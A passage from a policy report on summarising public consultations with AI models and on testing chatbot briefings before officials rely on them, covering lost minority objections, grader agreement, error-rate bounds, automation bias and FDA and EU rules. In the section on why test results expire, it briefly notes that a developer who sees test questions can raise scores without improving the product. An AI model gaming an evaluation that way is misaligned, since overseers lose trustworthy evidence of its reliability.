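A rare objection could disappear at several points in Consult's process. If the software divided the 1,000 replies into batches of 50, an average batch would include one or two about tax records among dozens about cost. The model might not list the objection as a topic. If it did, the merging step could put it under "privacy", or the neutral rewording could change "this is unlawful" to "legal framework". An official who saw either label would have little reason to seek legal advice.

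Something similar seems to have happened in Scotland. Reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times for points that the themes did not cover, while Consult used it 47 times. The reviewers later said that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's longer list before the final merging. They also thought they had changed the original themes too much, so their own editing may have caused some of the losses. Some had used "Other" only to record that a reply was negative, which suggests that the neutral themes left out something they wanted to know. In the later benefits consultation, officials chose the themes from the longer list.

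Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) studied a simpler version of the problem in *REFER*, where they call a summary fair if it represents each side in proportion to its share of the source texts. They had five models summarise sets of political tweets and product reviews in which the two sides were either equal or split 75 to 25. Given a plain request, the models produced summaries that were unfair by one of the study's measures 55 to 58 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that models, like people, rely on the most readily available information instead of on proportions, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

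Telling the models to be fair made little difference. Huang and colleagues then asked them to count how many texts took each side before writing the summary. Counting alone made GPT-4o-mini somewhat fairer on most measures but made Llama 3-8B, a small model, less fair on all of them. Counting worked better when the models were also told to think step by step, but the share of unfair summaries from GPT-4o-mini still fell only from 55 to 51 per cent. These models are old, and newer ones may count more reliably.

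But giving each point a proportional share of the summary would not protect the tax-records objection, which would get only 15 words out of 500. To protect a rare but important point, someone has to look for it separately.

Besides the main themes, CAT searches for what the Department for Transport calls "golden insights", points that only a few people make but that matter to the policy. In live pilots, officials approved 749 of these, and CAT's first draft had included 90 per cent of them. That figure is probably too high, because the officials started from CAT's list and read only a sample of the replies in the larger consultations, so a point that appeared in neither would not count as missed. When people listed themes without seeing CAT's, CAT found 124 of their 165.

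Having experts read the long submissions, as the water commission did, is also a good safeguard, because a regulator or charity with a legal objection will usually explain it at length. It would miss the same objection if a member of the public made it in two sentences on the online form.

Disagreement can also disappear even when a summary includes every view. In October 2025 the Canadian government consulted the public on its AI strategy and used four models to find themes in 64,600 responses. It also used AI to analyse 32 papers from its expert advisers. Geist (2026) argues in *An Illusion of Consensus* that the published summary of those papers softened blunt criticism into a list of balanced priorities. For example, several experts had blamed slow procurement and funding decisions for holding Canada back, but the summary did not acknowledge that these delays might already be doing harm.

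The models may not have been responsible for the summary's understated disagreement. Geist asked ChatGPT and Perplexity to summarise the same papers and specifically to identify areas of disagreement, and got a franker account. Officials who prefer a calm summary can ask for one or edit the draft. Readers could check Geist's complaint against the experts' papers, which the government had published, but they could not check how the public's responses were summarised because those were unpublished.

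### Fast tools and tired coders

Without these tools, a careful expert seldom reads every reply. In the early test of Consult, two policy advisers made procedural errors, such as skipping a reply or putting a label in the wrong place, in 29 of 1,200 cases, and they chose identical themes only 62 per cent of the time. Teams often build their list of themes from 100 to 200 replies, which might include three to six of the 30 about tax records. In very large consultations, some departments never read the replies outside that sample. A tool that processes every reply at least gives each one a chance of being reflected in the summary.

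AI tools can save a lot of time and money in analysing consultations. Consult took three minutes to process a sample that took people six hours. The UK's housing ministry, MHCLG, reports in *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) that a planning tool called PlanAI cut the analysis of one set of replies from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. The Department for Transport estimates that CAT saves 50 to 70 per cent of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, or £1.5 million to £4 million a year across the department. The department assumes that people would otherwise have rigorously coded every reply, so the saving is smaller wherever they would have coded only a sample.

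Faster analysis could help minority views if officials spent the time they saved on reading unusual replies. The Scottish reviewers said Consult let them concentrate on what the replies meant for the policy. But the reviewers also wanted to stop checking every reply, and a department could just as easily use the savings to cut staff.

Consistency is a more mixed benefit. It makes counts easier to compare, because the tool applies the same standard to every reply. But if the tool misreads the tax-records objection once, it is likely to misread it all 30 times. If six people divided the replies between them, and each had an independent, even chance of recognising the objection, the chance that all six would overlook it would be 1 in 64. Their judgements would not be fully independent, since they would share a list of themes, but differences between coders still make it less likely that all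 of them miss the same objection. CAT takes a majority vote among several model runs, which removes random slips but not a mistake that most of the runs share. The tool also can't reliably flag its own doubtful cases. When the developers checked the probabilities the model gave its answers, they found near-certainty for all of them, including the wrong ones.

Deciding how much risk of missing something to accept in return for speed is partly a political choice. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, reports that Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge used AI to analyse 63 United Nations texts in four ways and found no technical criterion for choosing between them. A department deciding on cycle lanes might reasonably accept losing a few comments, but one that has to show a court it considered every serious objection needs to be more careful. DSIT says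 it is still working through legal concerns about whether AI analysis preserves the need to read and consider all responses properly.

Counting themes will probably become less informative as replies become easier to produce. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, as saying that an AI tool for objecting to UK planning applications already exists. Schmitz suggests limiting each citizen to one reply. That would make it harder to inflate the numbers, but thousands of people could still submit the same AI-written argument. A flood of such replies would further reduce the share that came from the 30 people with the legal objection, even though their argument would be just as strong.

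## Tests and safeguards needed before chatbots inform decisions

Whether a chatbot's summaries are good enough depends on who will use them and for what. Assurance means giving evidence and argument that outsiders can check to show that a system is good enough for a stated use. Railway and nuclear engineers have long written such arguments before running dangerous equipment, and a government department could do the same before relying on a chatbot.

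Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether to allow supervised consumption rooms, where people take illegal drugs with a nurse present. Supporters believe the rooms prevent overdose deaths. Opponents believe they bring drug dealing to the area and that the state should not accommodate illegal drug use at all. The ministry wants a chatbot to write the two-page briefings that officials read before they advise the minister. (The ministry and its numbers are fictional.)

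### An argument for one stated use

A ministry needs a more specific claim to test than "the chatbot is accurate". It could claim that officials who read the chatbot's briefings understand the evidence at least as well as those who read an analyst's, and that at most one briefing in 100 reaches them with a serious error, meaning a false statement or an omission that could change their advice. The ministry should also specify the version of the chatbot, the documents it searches and the checks an analyst makes before passing a briefing on.

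| What the ministry has to show | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The sources support the statements | Graders compare statements with the cited passages | A cited study of hospital patients turns out to be the only support for a claim about the rooms |
| Nothing decisive is missing | Graders compare briefings with a list of decisive points | An opponent of the rooms names a sound, decisive study that is not on the list |
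| Serious errors are rare | Several hundred tests on questions officials really ask | Most of the tests are near-copies of each other |
| Analysts catch many of the errors that remain | A trial with planted errors | Analysts approve most of the faulty briefings |
| Officials understand the evidence as well as before | A randomised comparison with analysts' briefings | Officials recall more facts but overlook the main objection |
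| The ministry still uses the product it tested | A record of versions and repeated tests | The supplier changes the model without notice |

Stating in advance what would defeat each part of the argument gives critics something specific to look for. The ministry should show the argument to both supporters and opponents of the rooms, since outsiders exposed the invented references in official documents.

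A strong argument for this use would not justify other uses. Someone who asks the same chatbot whether it is safe to inject alone has no analyst to check the answer and may act on it within minutes.

### What to measure and who should grade it

The ministry would need at least seven measures, and no one kind of grader is suitable for all of them.

| Measure | Who grades it | What a model could do |
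|---|---|---|
| Support for each claim | Two trained readers with the sources in front of them | Most of the grading, if people check a sample |
| Omissions, weighted by consequence | Specialists from both sides write the list, and readers mark what is missing | Mark whether a listed point appears |
| Scope | Readers with research training | Flag lost age limits, doses or time periods |
| Framing | Supporters and opponents who don't know who wrote the briefing | Flag loaded words |
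| Expressed uncertainty | Specialists who rated the evidence beforehand | Judge how certain the wording sounds |
| Consistency across wordings and languages | Readers fluent in each language | Find answers that differ |
| Effect on decisions | People who mark officials' answers without knowing which briefing they read | Help mark the answers, but not stand in for the officials |

Two people should grade each briefing independently, and the ministry should publish how well they agree on each measure. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that researchers often developed a grading scheme for a single project with only one evaluator, and did not always report agreement between evaluators.

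A plain percentage can make agreement look much better than it is when faults are rare. Suppose two graders each flag 50 of 1,000 statements, but only 10 of those are the same. They agree on 920 statements, or 92 per cent, mostly because both let them pass. If each had flagged 5 per cent at random, they would have agreed on 90.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

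Here κ is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, so agreement is not much better than chance. These graders hardly agree on what counts as a fault, and the ministry would need to rewrite the graders' instructions before using any of the results.

The two sides would disagree about what belongs in a briefing, so to test for omissions, the ministry could ask each side to list the points it considers decisive, with a source for each. A statistician or lawyer could then strike out any point that its source doesn't support. The ministry should finish the lists before anyone sees a briefing, or the graders may accept the chatbot's selection.

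Suppose the final list has 20 points. Two could reverse the decision and carry a weight of 10 each, six could change its conditions and carry 3 each, and twelve are useful background and carry 1 each, for a total weight of 50. A briefing that leaves out one of the two points that could reverse the decision covers 95 per cent of the list but only 80 per cent of the weight. A briefing that leaves out five background points covers only 75 per cent of the list but 90 per cent of the weight, and is the better briefing. The ministry should also count the omission of any point that could reverse the decision as a serious error, however good the average is.

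Software can also look for omissions that depend on where a fact appears in the source. Alessa and colleagues divided each source into thirds and compared each third's meaning with the summary's. In about 6 per cent of cases, the summary was clearly closer in meaning to the beginning than to the middle. This method can find neglected passages in a long document with little effort, but the beginning of a scientific paper may deserve more room, so a person still has to judge whether anything important is missing.

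**Scope and uncertainty.** Graders checking scope should record what changed and whether the change could affect the advice. Changing "in one city" to "in cities" is a bigger change than turning "the room reduced deaths" into "the room reduces deaths". To grade uncertainty, specialists can rate the evidence for each main claim as strong, moderate or weak, while other graders, who can't see those ratings, judge how certain the briefing sounds. A briefing that puts "may" in every sentence should also score badly, because readers can't tell which claims rest on a large trial and which are guesses.

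To test the framing of a chatbot's briefings, the ministry could have supporters and opponents of a policy mark the passages they think are unfair in a mixture of briefings by analysts and the chatbot. Paired prompts won't work for this because a briefing has no opposite. If opponents mark twice as many passages as supporters in the chatbot's briefings, but about the same number in the analysts', the chatbot's emphasis is probably responsible. The ministry should report agreement within each camp, since kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, would be low between camps that can reasonably differ about what is unfair.

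**Consistency.** Officials who want the same briefing may ask "How many lives would the rooms save?" or "How much crime would they cause?" Both answers should include the decisive points. If the chatbot includes a point 90 per cent of the time and ten officials each request a briefing, the chance that all ten see it is 35 per cent (0.9<sup>10</sup>). The audit of election answers in English and Spanish found that translation can widen such gaps, so a ministry that works in two languages has to test both.

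Alessa and colleagues tested whether models judged news consistently. They asked models whether a story was true, then asked about a falsified version, and gave credit only if both answers were right. A model that calls everything true gets half of the individual questions right but none of the pairs. Llama 3, a small and now old model, got 26 per cent of the pairs right on news published before its training ended.

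A ministry testing how a chatbot's briefings affect officials' advice on drug policy can't mark that advice as right or wrong, because the policy is contested. It can test whether officials know the decisive facts and can state the best argument against their preferred option. In a randomised trial, some officials would read the chatbot's briefings and others an analyst's. The trial would need about 290 officials in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 70 per cent in the share who pass this test. Few ministries have that many people working on drug policy, so most would have to recruit from other departments or settle for detecting only larger effects.

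### When a model may be the grader

People cannot read tens of thousands of test answers closely, so a model will have to grade some of them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has begun to consider how this might work for medical products in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no requirements and was open for comment until 19 October 2026. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that FDA wants graders, including those that are language models, to be independent of both the company that sells the device and the developer of the device's model. Innolitics helps companies obtain FDA clearance and had argued for model graders since 2024, so it has an interest in the idea.

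Using a grader model from a different company may not be enough, since models from different developers can miss the same faults. Before using a model as a grader, the ministry should have people grade a random sample without seeing the model's verdicts. It should then report kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, both between the people and the model and between two people. It should calculate kappa separately for each measure, because a model that is good at checking quotations may be poor at judging emphasis.

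A model is especially useful for choosing which chatbot answers people should check. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers contain a serious error, and the model flags 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 95 faulty answers and 495 sound ones. Only 16 per cent of the flags would be correct, and using the number of flags to calculate the chatbot's error rate would overstate it almost sixfold. But people could check all 590 flagged answers and find nearly every serious error without reading the other 9,410. They should still read a random sample of the unflagged answers, in case the model misses more errors than expected.

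### How many tests rule out a rare error

Suppose the ministry tests 300 briefings and finds no serious error. If each briefing has a probability *p* of containing one, and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>

This equals 5 per cent when *p* is 0.00994, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is just under 1 per cent. For other numbers of tests, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

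| Tests with no serious error | 95% upper bound | Errors this allows in a million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 100 |

The true rate could be far below the bound, but the test can't show this. A ministry that produces 200 briefings a year might accept a rate of 1 per cent, or two serious errors a year, if its analysts now make three. The same result is much less reassuring for a public chatbot. More than 200 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, so if each received one answer, a rate of 1 per cent would mean more than two million serious errors a week.

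One serious error in 300 tests raises the upper bound to about 1.6 per cent, so the ministry could no longer support its claim of one in 100. To support that claim, it would need about 475 tests with only one error. It should fix the number of tests and the pass mark in advance, because a tester who keeps going until the result looks good will sometimes pass a bad system.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the 300 tests consist of 30 questions in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of a question succeed or fail together, the ministry has in effect run only 30 tests, and the bound is 9.5 per cent. If graders catch only 70 per cent of serious errors, the bound after 300 apparently clean tests rises from 1 to 1.4 per cent.

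Random tests are slow to find unusual faults, so the ministry should add deliberately hard cases, such as a folder of 60 papers in which only one reports that a room closed because of a legal challenge. Failures on these cases can show what to fix, but the ministry should exclude them from its estimate of the ordinary error rate.

For medical products, FDA doubts that anyone can test a representative range of inputs and outputs, because there may be too many. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes FDA's alternative, which resembles the way doctors qualify. Examiners test doctors on a range of skills, because an exam can't cover every patient they will meet, and the doctors then practise under supervision. Innolitics lists ten skills in FDA's proposal, including recognising emergencies, asking for missing information, working out doses and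 performing equally well for people with different dialects or levels of literacy. FDA would count both excessive reassurance and sending everyone to hospital as faults.

This is a sensible way to cover more ground, but passing one version of a case is weaker evidence about the next for a chatbot than for a doctor. An examiner who sees a doctor handle chest pain well can reasonably expect the doctor to do so again, whereas a small change in wording can change a chatbot's answer.

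### Why a test result expires

Almost every part of a chatbot can change while its name stays the same. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the model, prompts, document retrieval method, safety filters and interface among the parts that can change a product's behaviour. The FDA proposes to evaluate the finished product as people will use it, not just the underlying model. The dispute over whether an election audit had tested the version of Claude that voters use shows why this is wise.

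If the supplier updates the model, the 300 clean tests are evidence about a product the ministry no longer uses. They might still be a good guide after a minor update, but the ministry can't know which updates are minor until it tests again. The search index, the stored collection of pages the model searches, may also change even if the model doesn't. If a campaign group published 50 well-organised pages on consumption rooms, or a journal retracted a trial, the same question would produce a different briefing.

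A model without search also becomes less reliable as the world changes. In the paired news test, Llama 3's score fell from 26 to 21 per cent on events after its training.

Companies that build medical products on somebody else's model have the same problem, because the supplier may change it without telling them. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA has asked how contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to such updates. Innolitics has proposed repeating a test every night. If the ministry reran 100 questions each night, and an update had raised the rate of serious errors from almost nothing to 5 per cent, it would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one that night. The chance would be 63 per cent for a rise to 1 per cent, and only about 10 per cent for a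 rise to 0.1 per cent. Nightly tests can therefore catch a large rise in errors quickly but could miss a small one for weeks.

The ministry should keep some test questions secret and replace them from time to time, since a developer who has seen them can improve the score without improving the product. It could also pay for a fixed version of the model and give it a fixed folder of documents. Somebody would then know about every change, but the folder would slowly go out of date, and an official would have to decide what belongs in it. A fixed folder may be an advantage for a contested policy, because both sides can inspect 60 documents more easily than a search engine.

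### What human checkers catch

Departments often rely on a person to check what a chatbot writes, but automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, makes this check less reliable. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's rules on software that advises clinicians, distinguishes two results of this bias: people follow bad advice, or they fail to act because the software didn't prompt them to. The second is the greater danger with summaries, because a fact left out of a summary can't prompt the reader to act.

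FDA gives thin evidence for its concern. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that the agency cites a single article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. Other evidence is stronger. Alessa and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Choi and others in which experts accepted language models' suggestions with little revision. Seeing the software's answers first also seems to have swayed some of the people who checked consultation replies, and members of the public in the Oxford trial were poor at picking out a chatbot's correct suggestions.

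Even an alert analyst may not have time to check a chatbot's briefing fully. Suppose the briefing summarises 60 documents and makes 40 claims. If it takes two minutes to find and read the passage behind each claim, checking them all takes 80 minutes. To find what the briefing left out, the analyst has to read all 60 documents. At 15 minutes each, that takes 15 hours, perhaps as long as writing the briefing without a chatbot. Under time pressure, most people will check the claims but not look for omissions.

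Suppose that 5 out of 100 briefings contain a serious false statement and 10 have a serious omission. An analyst who catches 90 per cent of the false statements and 20 per cent of the omissions would miss an average of 0.5 false statements and 8 omissions. Officials at the ministry would still get a seriously faulty briefing about one time in twelve, even though a person had checked every one.

Several designs could make checking easier or more effective.

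Links that open the exact passage supporting a claim, with the sentence highlighted, might let an analyst check the claim in 20 seconds instead of two minutes. Checking 40 claims would then take less than 15 minutes. The links should also help analysts check a claim's scope, because words like "in one city" often appear next to the highlighted sentence. They don't help analysts find omissions, and a page full of links may make a briefing seem more complete than it is.

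The chatbot could write two summaries from the same folder, one making the best case for the rooms and the other the best case against them. A fact that appears in only one summary is probably worth a closer look. In the earlier example of the back-pain tablet, someone who read both the favourable and unfavourable summaries would learn about the benefit, the dizziness and the funder. But the same model could miss a legal obstacle in both summaries, and where the evidence is lopsided, giving each side equal length could make them seem equally well supported. The chatbot would have to state how strong each case is, and graders would have to test whether it does so correctly.

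Before opening a chatbot's briefing, an analyst can spend ten minutes listing what it ought to cover, so that the chatbot's selection has less influence on what the analyst looks for. The chatbot could also list the documents it did not use, with a reason for each. Checking that list is much quicker than checking the documents themselves.

**Planted errors.** The ministry could remove a decisive point from some briefings to see whether analysts notice, then restore it before any official reads them. If analysts caught 30 of 50 omissions, the rate would be 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 46 to 72 per cent. That would be precise enough for the ministry to judge whether human checking is as reliable as it must be for the ministry's argument to hold. The test would also tend to keep analysts alert, since they would know that the next briefing might have something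 missing.

### Which rules apply in December 2026

General chatbots largely fall outside medical rules in Europe and the United States because those rules depend heavily on what the maker intends a product to do.

In the US, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out which software for clinicians counts as a medical device. The law exempts software that meets four conditions. It must:

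- not process medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces
- display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's records or published studies
- support a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
- let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software

A tool that summarises trials for a doctor can meet all four criteria, but FDA reasons that a tool for urgent decisions cannot, because the doctor would have no time to review the basis for its output. The non-binding guidance also calls for sources and inputs that don't omit material information. This is one of the few official provisions to mention omission, but it covers only what goes into the software, so a tool could start with complete studies and still drop the side effects from its summary.

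The exemption covers only tools that professionals use. FDA considers software that gives patients recommendations about disease to be a device, although it chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health supports medical care and "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), by two Harvard students, argues that this disclaimer should not decide whether the product is a device, because FDA may also consider how it works and how its maker knows people use it. That argument is plausible for a service that invites people to upload medical records. It is harder to apply to ordinary chatbots, because people also use search engines to diagnose themselves, and few would call a search engine a medical device.

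FDA's August discussion paper leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices, according to Covington. But FDA did propose ranking functions by how strongly they direct the user and how bad a wrong answer would be. Innolitics says that advice on a cream for poison ivy would rank low, advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank high, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the ranking. The agency received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026), but the discussion paper is still only a request for views.

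European law has a similar gap. *Emerging shadow health systems* (van Kolfschooten and Petročnik, 2026) explains that the EU's rules on medical devices apply only if the manufacturer intends a medical purpose, as the EU's highest court has confirmed. Software that counts as a medical device is generally "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties on risk management, data and documentation. A chatbot whose maker disclaims any medical purpose therefore avoids both sets of rules. The remaining rules, for general-purpose AI, do not require the developer to show that health advice is safe or effective. The paper suggests presuming a medical purpose whenever software uses clinical-grade data to produce personal health guidance, unless the maker can show otherwise.

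The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU postponed them in July, to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover. The list includes recruitment and decisions on public benefits, but not briefing officials on drug policy. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has required even older systems to mark the text they generate as artificial, but the mark doesn't show an official whether a briefing omits anything.

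The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may be more useful. On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the act. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026) reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections and to users' physical and mental well-being. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* (2026) adds that independent auditors must check this work every year, and that a company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

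ChatGPT is the first AI assistant designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the resulting duties apply to its search function. These duties concern risks to society, so an auditor could approve OpenAI's procedures without grading a single summary. But the law also gives approved researchers access to data. If that data includes a sample of what people ask, researchers could estimate how often ordinary users get bad answers, which audits with invented questions can't do.

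Researchers have their own reporting standards. CHART covers studies of chatbots that give health advice or summarise clinical evidence, and TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of language models in health care more generally. Both are checklists of what authors should report, such as the exact model, the prompts and how people graded the answers. Following them would resolve many of the doubts about which version of ChatGPT a study tested and whether the researchers used the website. But the checklists don't bind companies or set a pass mark for chatbots, so a study can follow them perfectly and still find that a chatbot is dangerous. Cochrane's rules for review authors go further, because they hold authors responsible for the result.

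None of these rules would stop the fictional ministry from using an untested chatbot for its briefings. The ministry would have to adopt the assurance argument voluntarily, or its government would have to require it.

### The case against heavy requirements

Testing takes time, and people may die while they wait for a useful tool. Suppose a health chatbot would prevent 100 deaths a year and cause 10. If another year of testing would halve the deaths it causes, the delay would lead to 90 more deaths that year and then prevent five a year, so it would take 18 years to make up the loss. If the chatbot would instead cause 80 deaths a year, the delay would lead to only 20 more deaths and then prevent 40 a year, making up the loss in six months. Whether to wait therefore depends on how much harm the tool does, which nobody can know without some testing.

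People may also be worse off without chatbots. Chatbots did better than search engines in the test on foreign propaganda, and patients who can't get an appointment may otherwise ask nobody. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik accept that chatbots can help people who face barriers to care. They add that these people have the fewest chances to have a doctor correct a mistake, so they have the most to gain or lose depending on how good the chatbot is.

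Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, welcomed the FDA's light approach to low-risk health products and quoted an estimate that AI could save 5 to 10 per cent of US health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year. That estimate covers AI throughout health care, so it is little help in deciding whether a chatbot should have to pass a test before it advises patients.

A more practical proposal is to test less before release and monitor more closely afterwards. The FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device in return for stronger monitoring. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before release tests one version of a product at one moment, and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Because test results go out of date, some of the effort should come after release.

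But monitoring that relies on complaints would miss omissions, the main fault of summaries. A patient may complain about a false telephone number but will seldom complain about a warning that never appeared. One of the FDA's options is to have independent clinicians review samples of real answers. They could find omissions if they also saw the patient's records or the sources. A company that wants lighter tests before release should have to pay for these reviews.

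The ministry can test the chatbot carefully without delaying its work. FDA's discussion paper describes shadow deployment, in which a system works on real cases but nobody acts on its output. For three months, the chatbot could write a briefing whenever an analyst does, while officials continue to read only the analyst's. Graders would compare each pair without knowing which briefing the chatbot wrote. At 200 briefings a year, this would produce about 50 pairs, too few to rule out rare errors but enough to show whether the chatbot often leaves out decisive points. If it does, the ministry has lost only the graders' time. If the analysts leave out more, the ministry has a good reason to start using the chatbot and to check its analysts' briefings more carefully.
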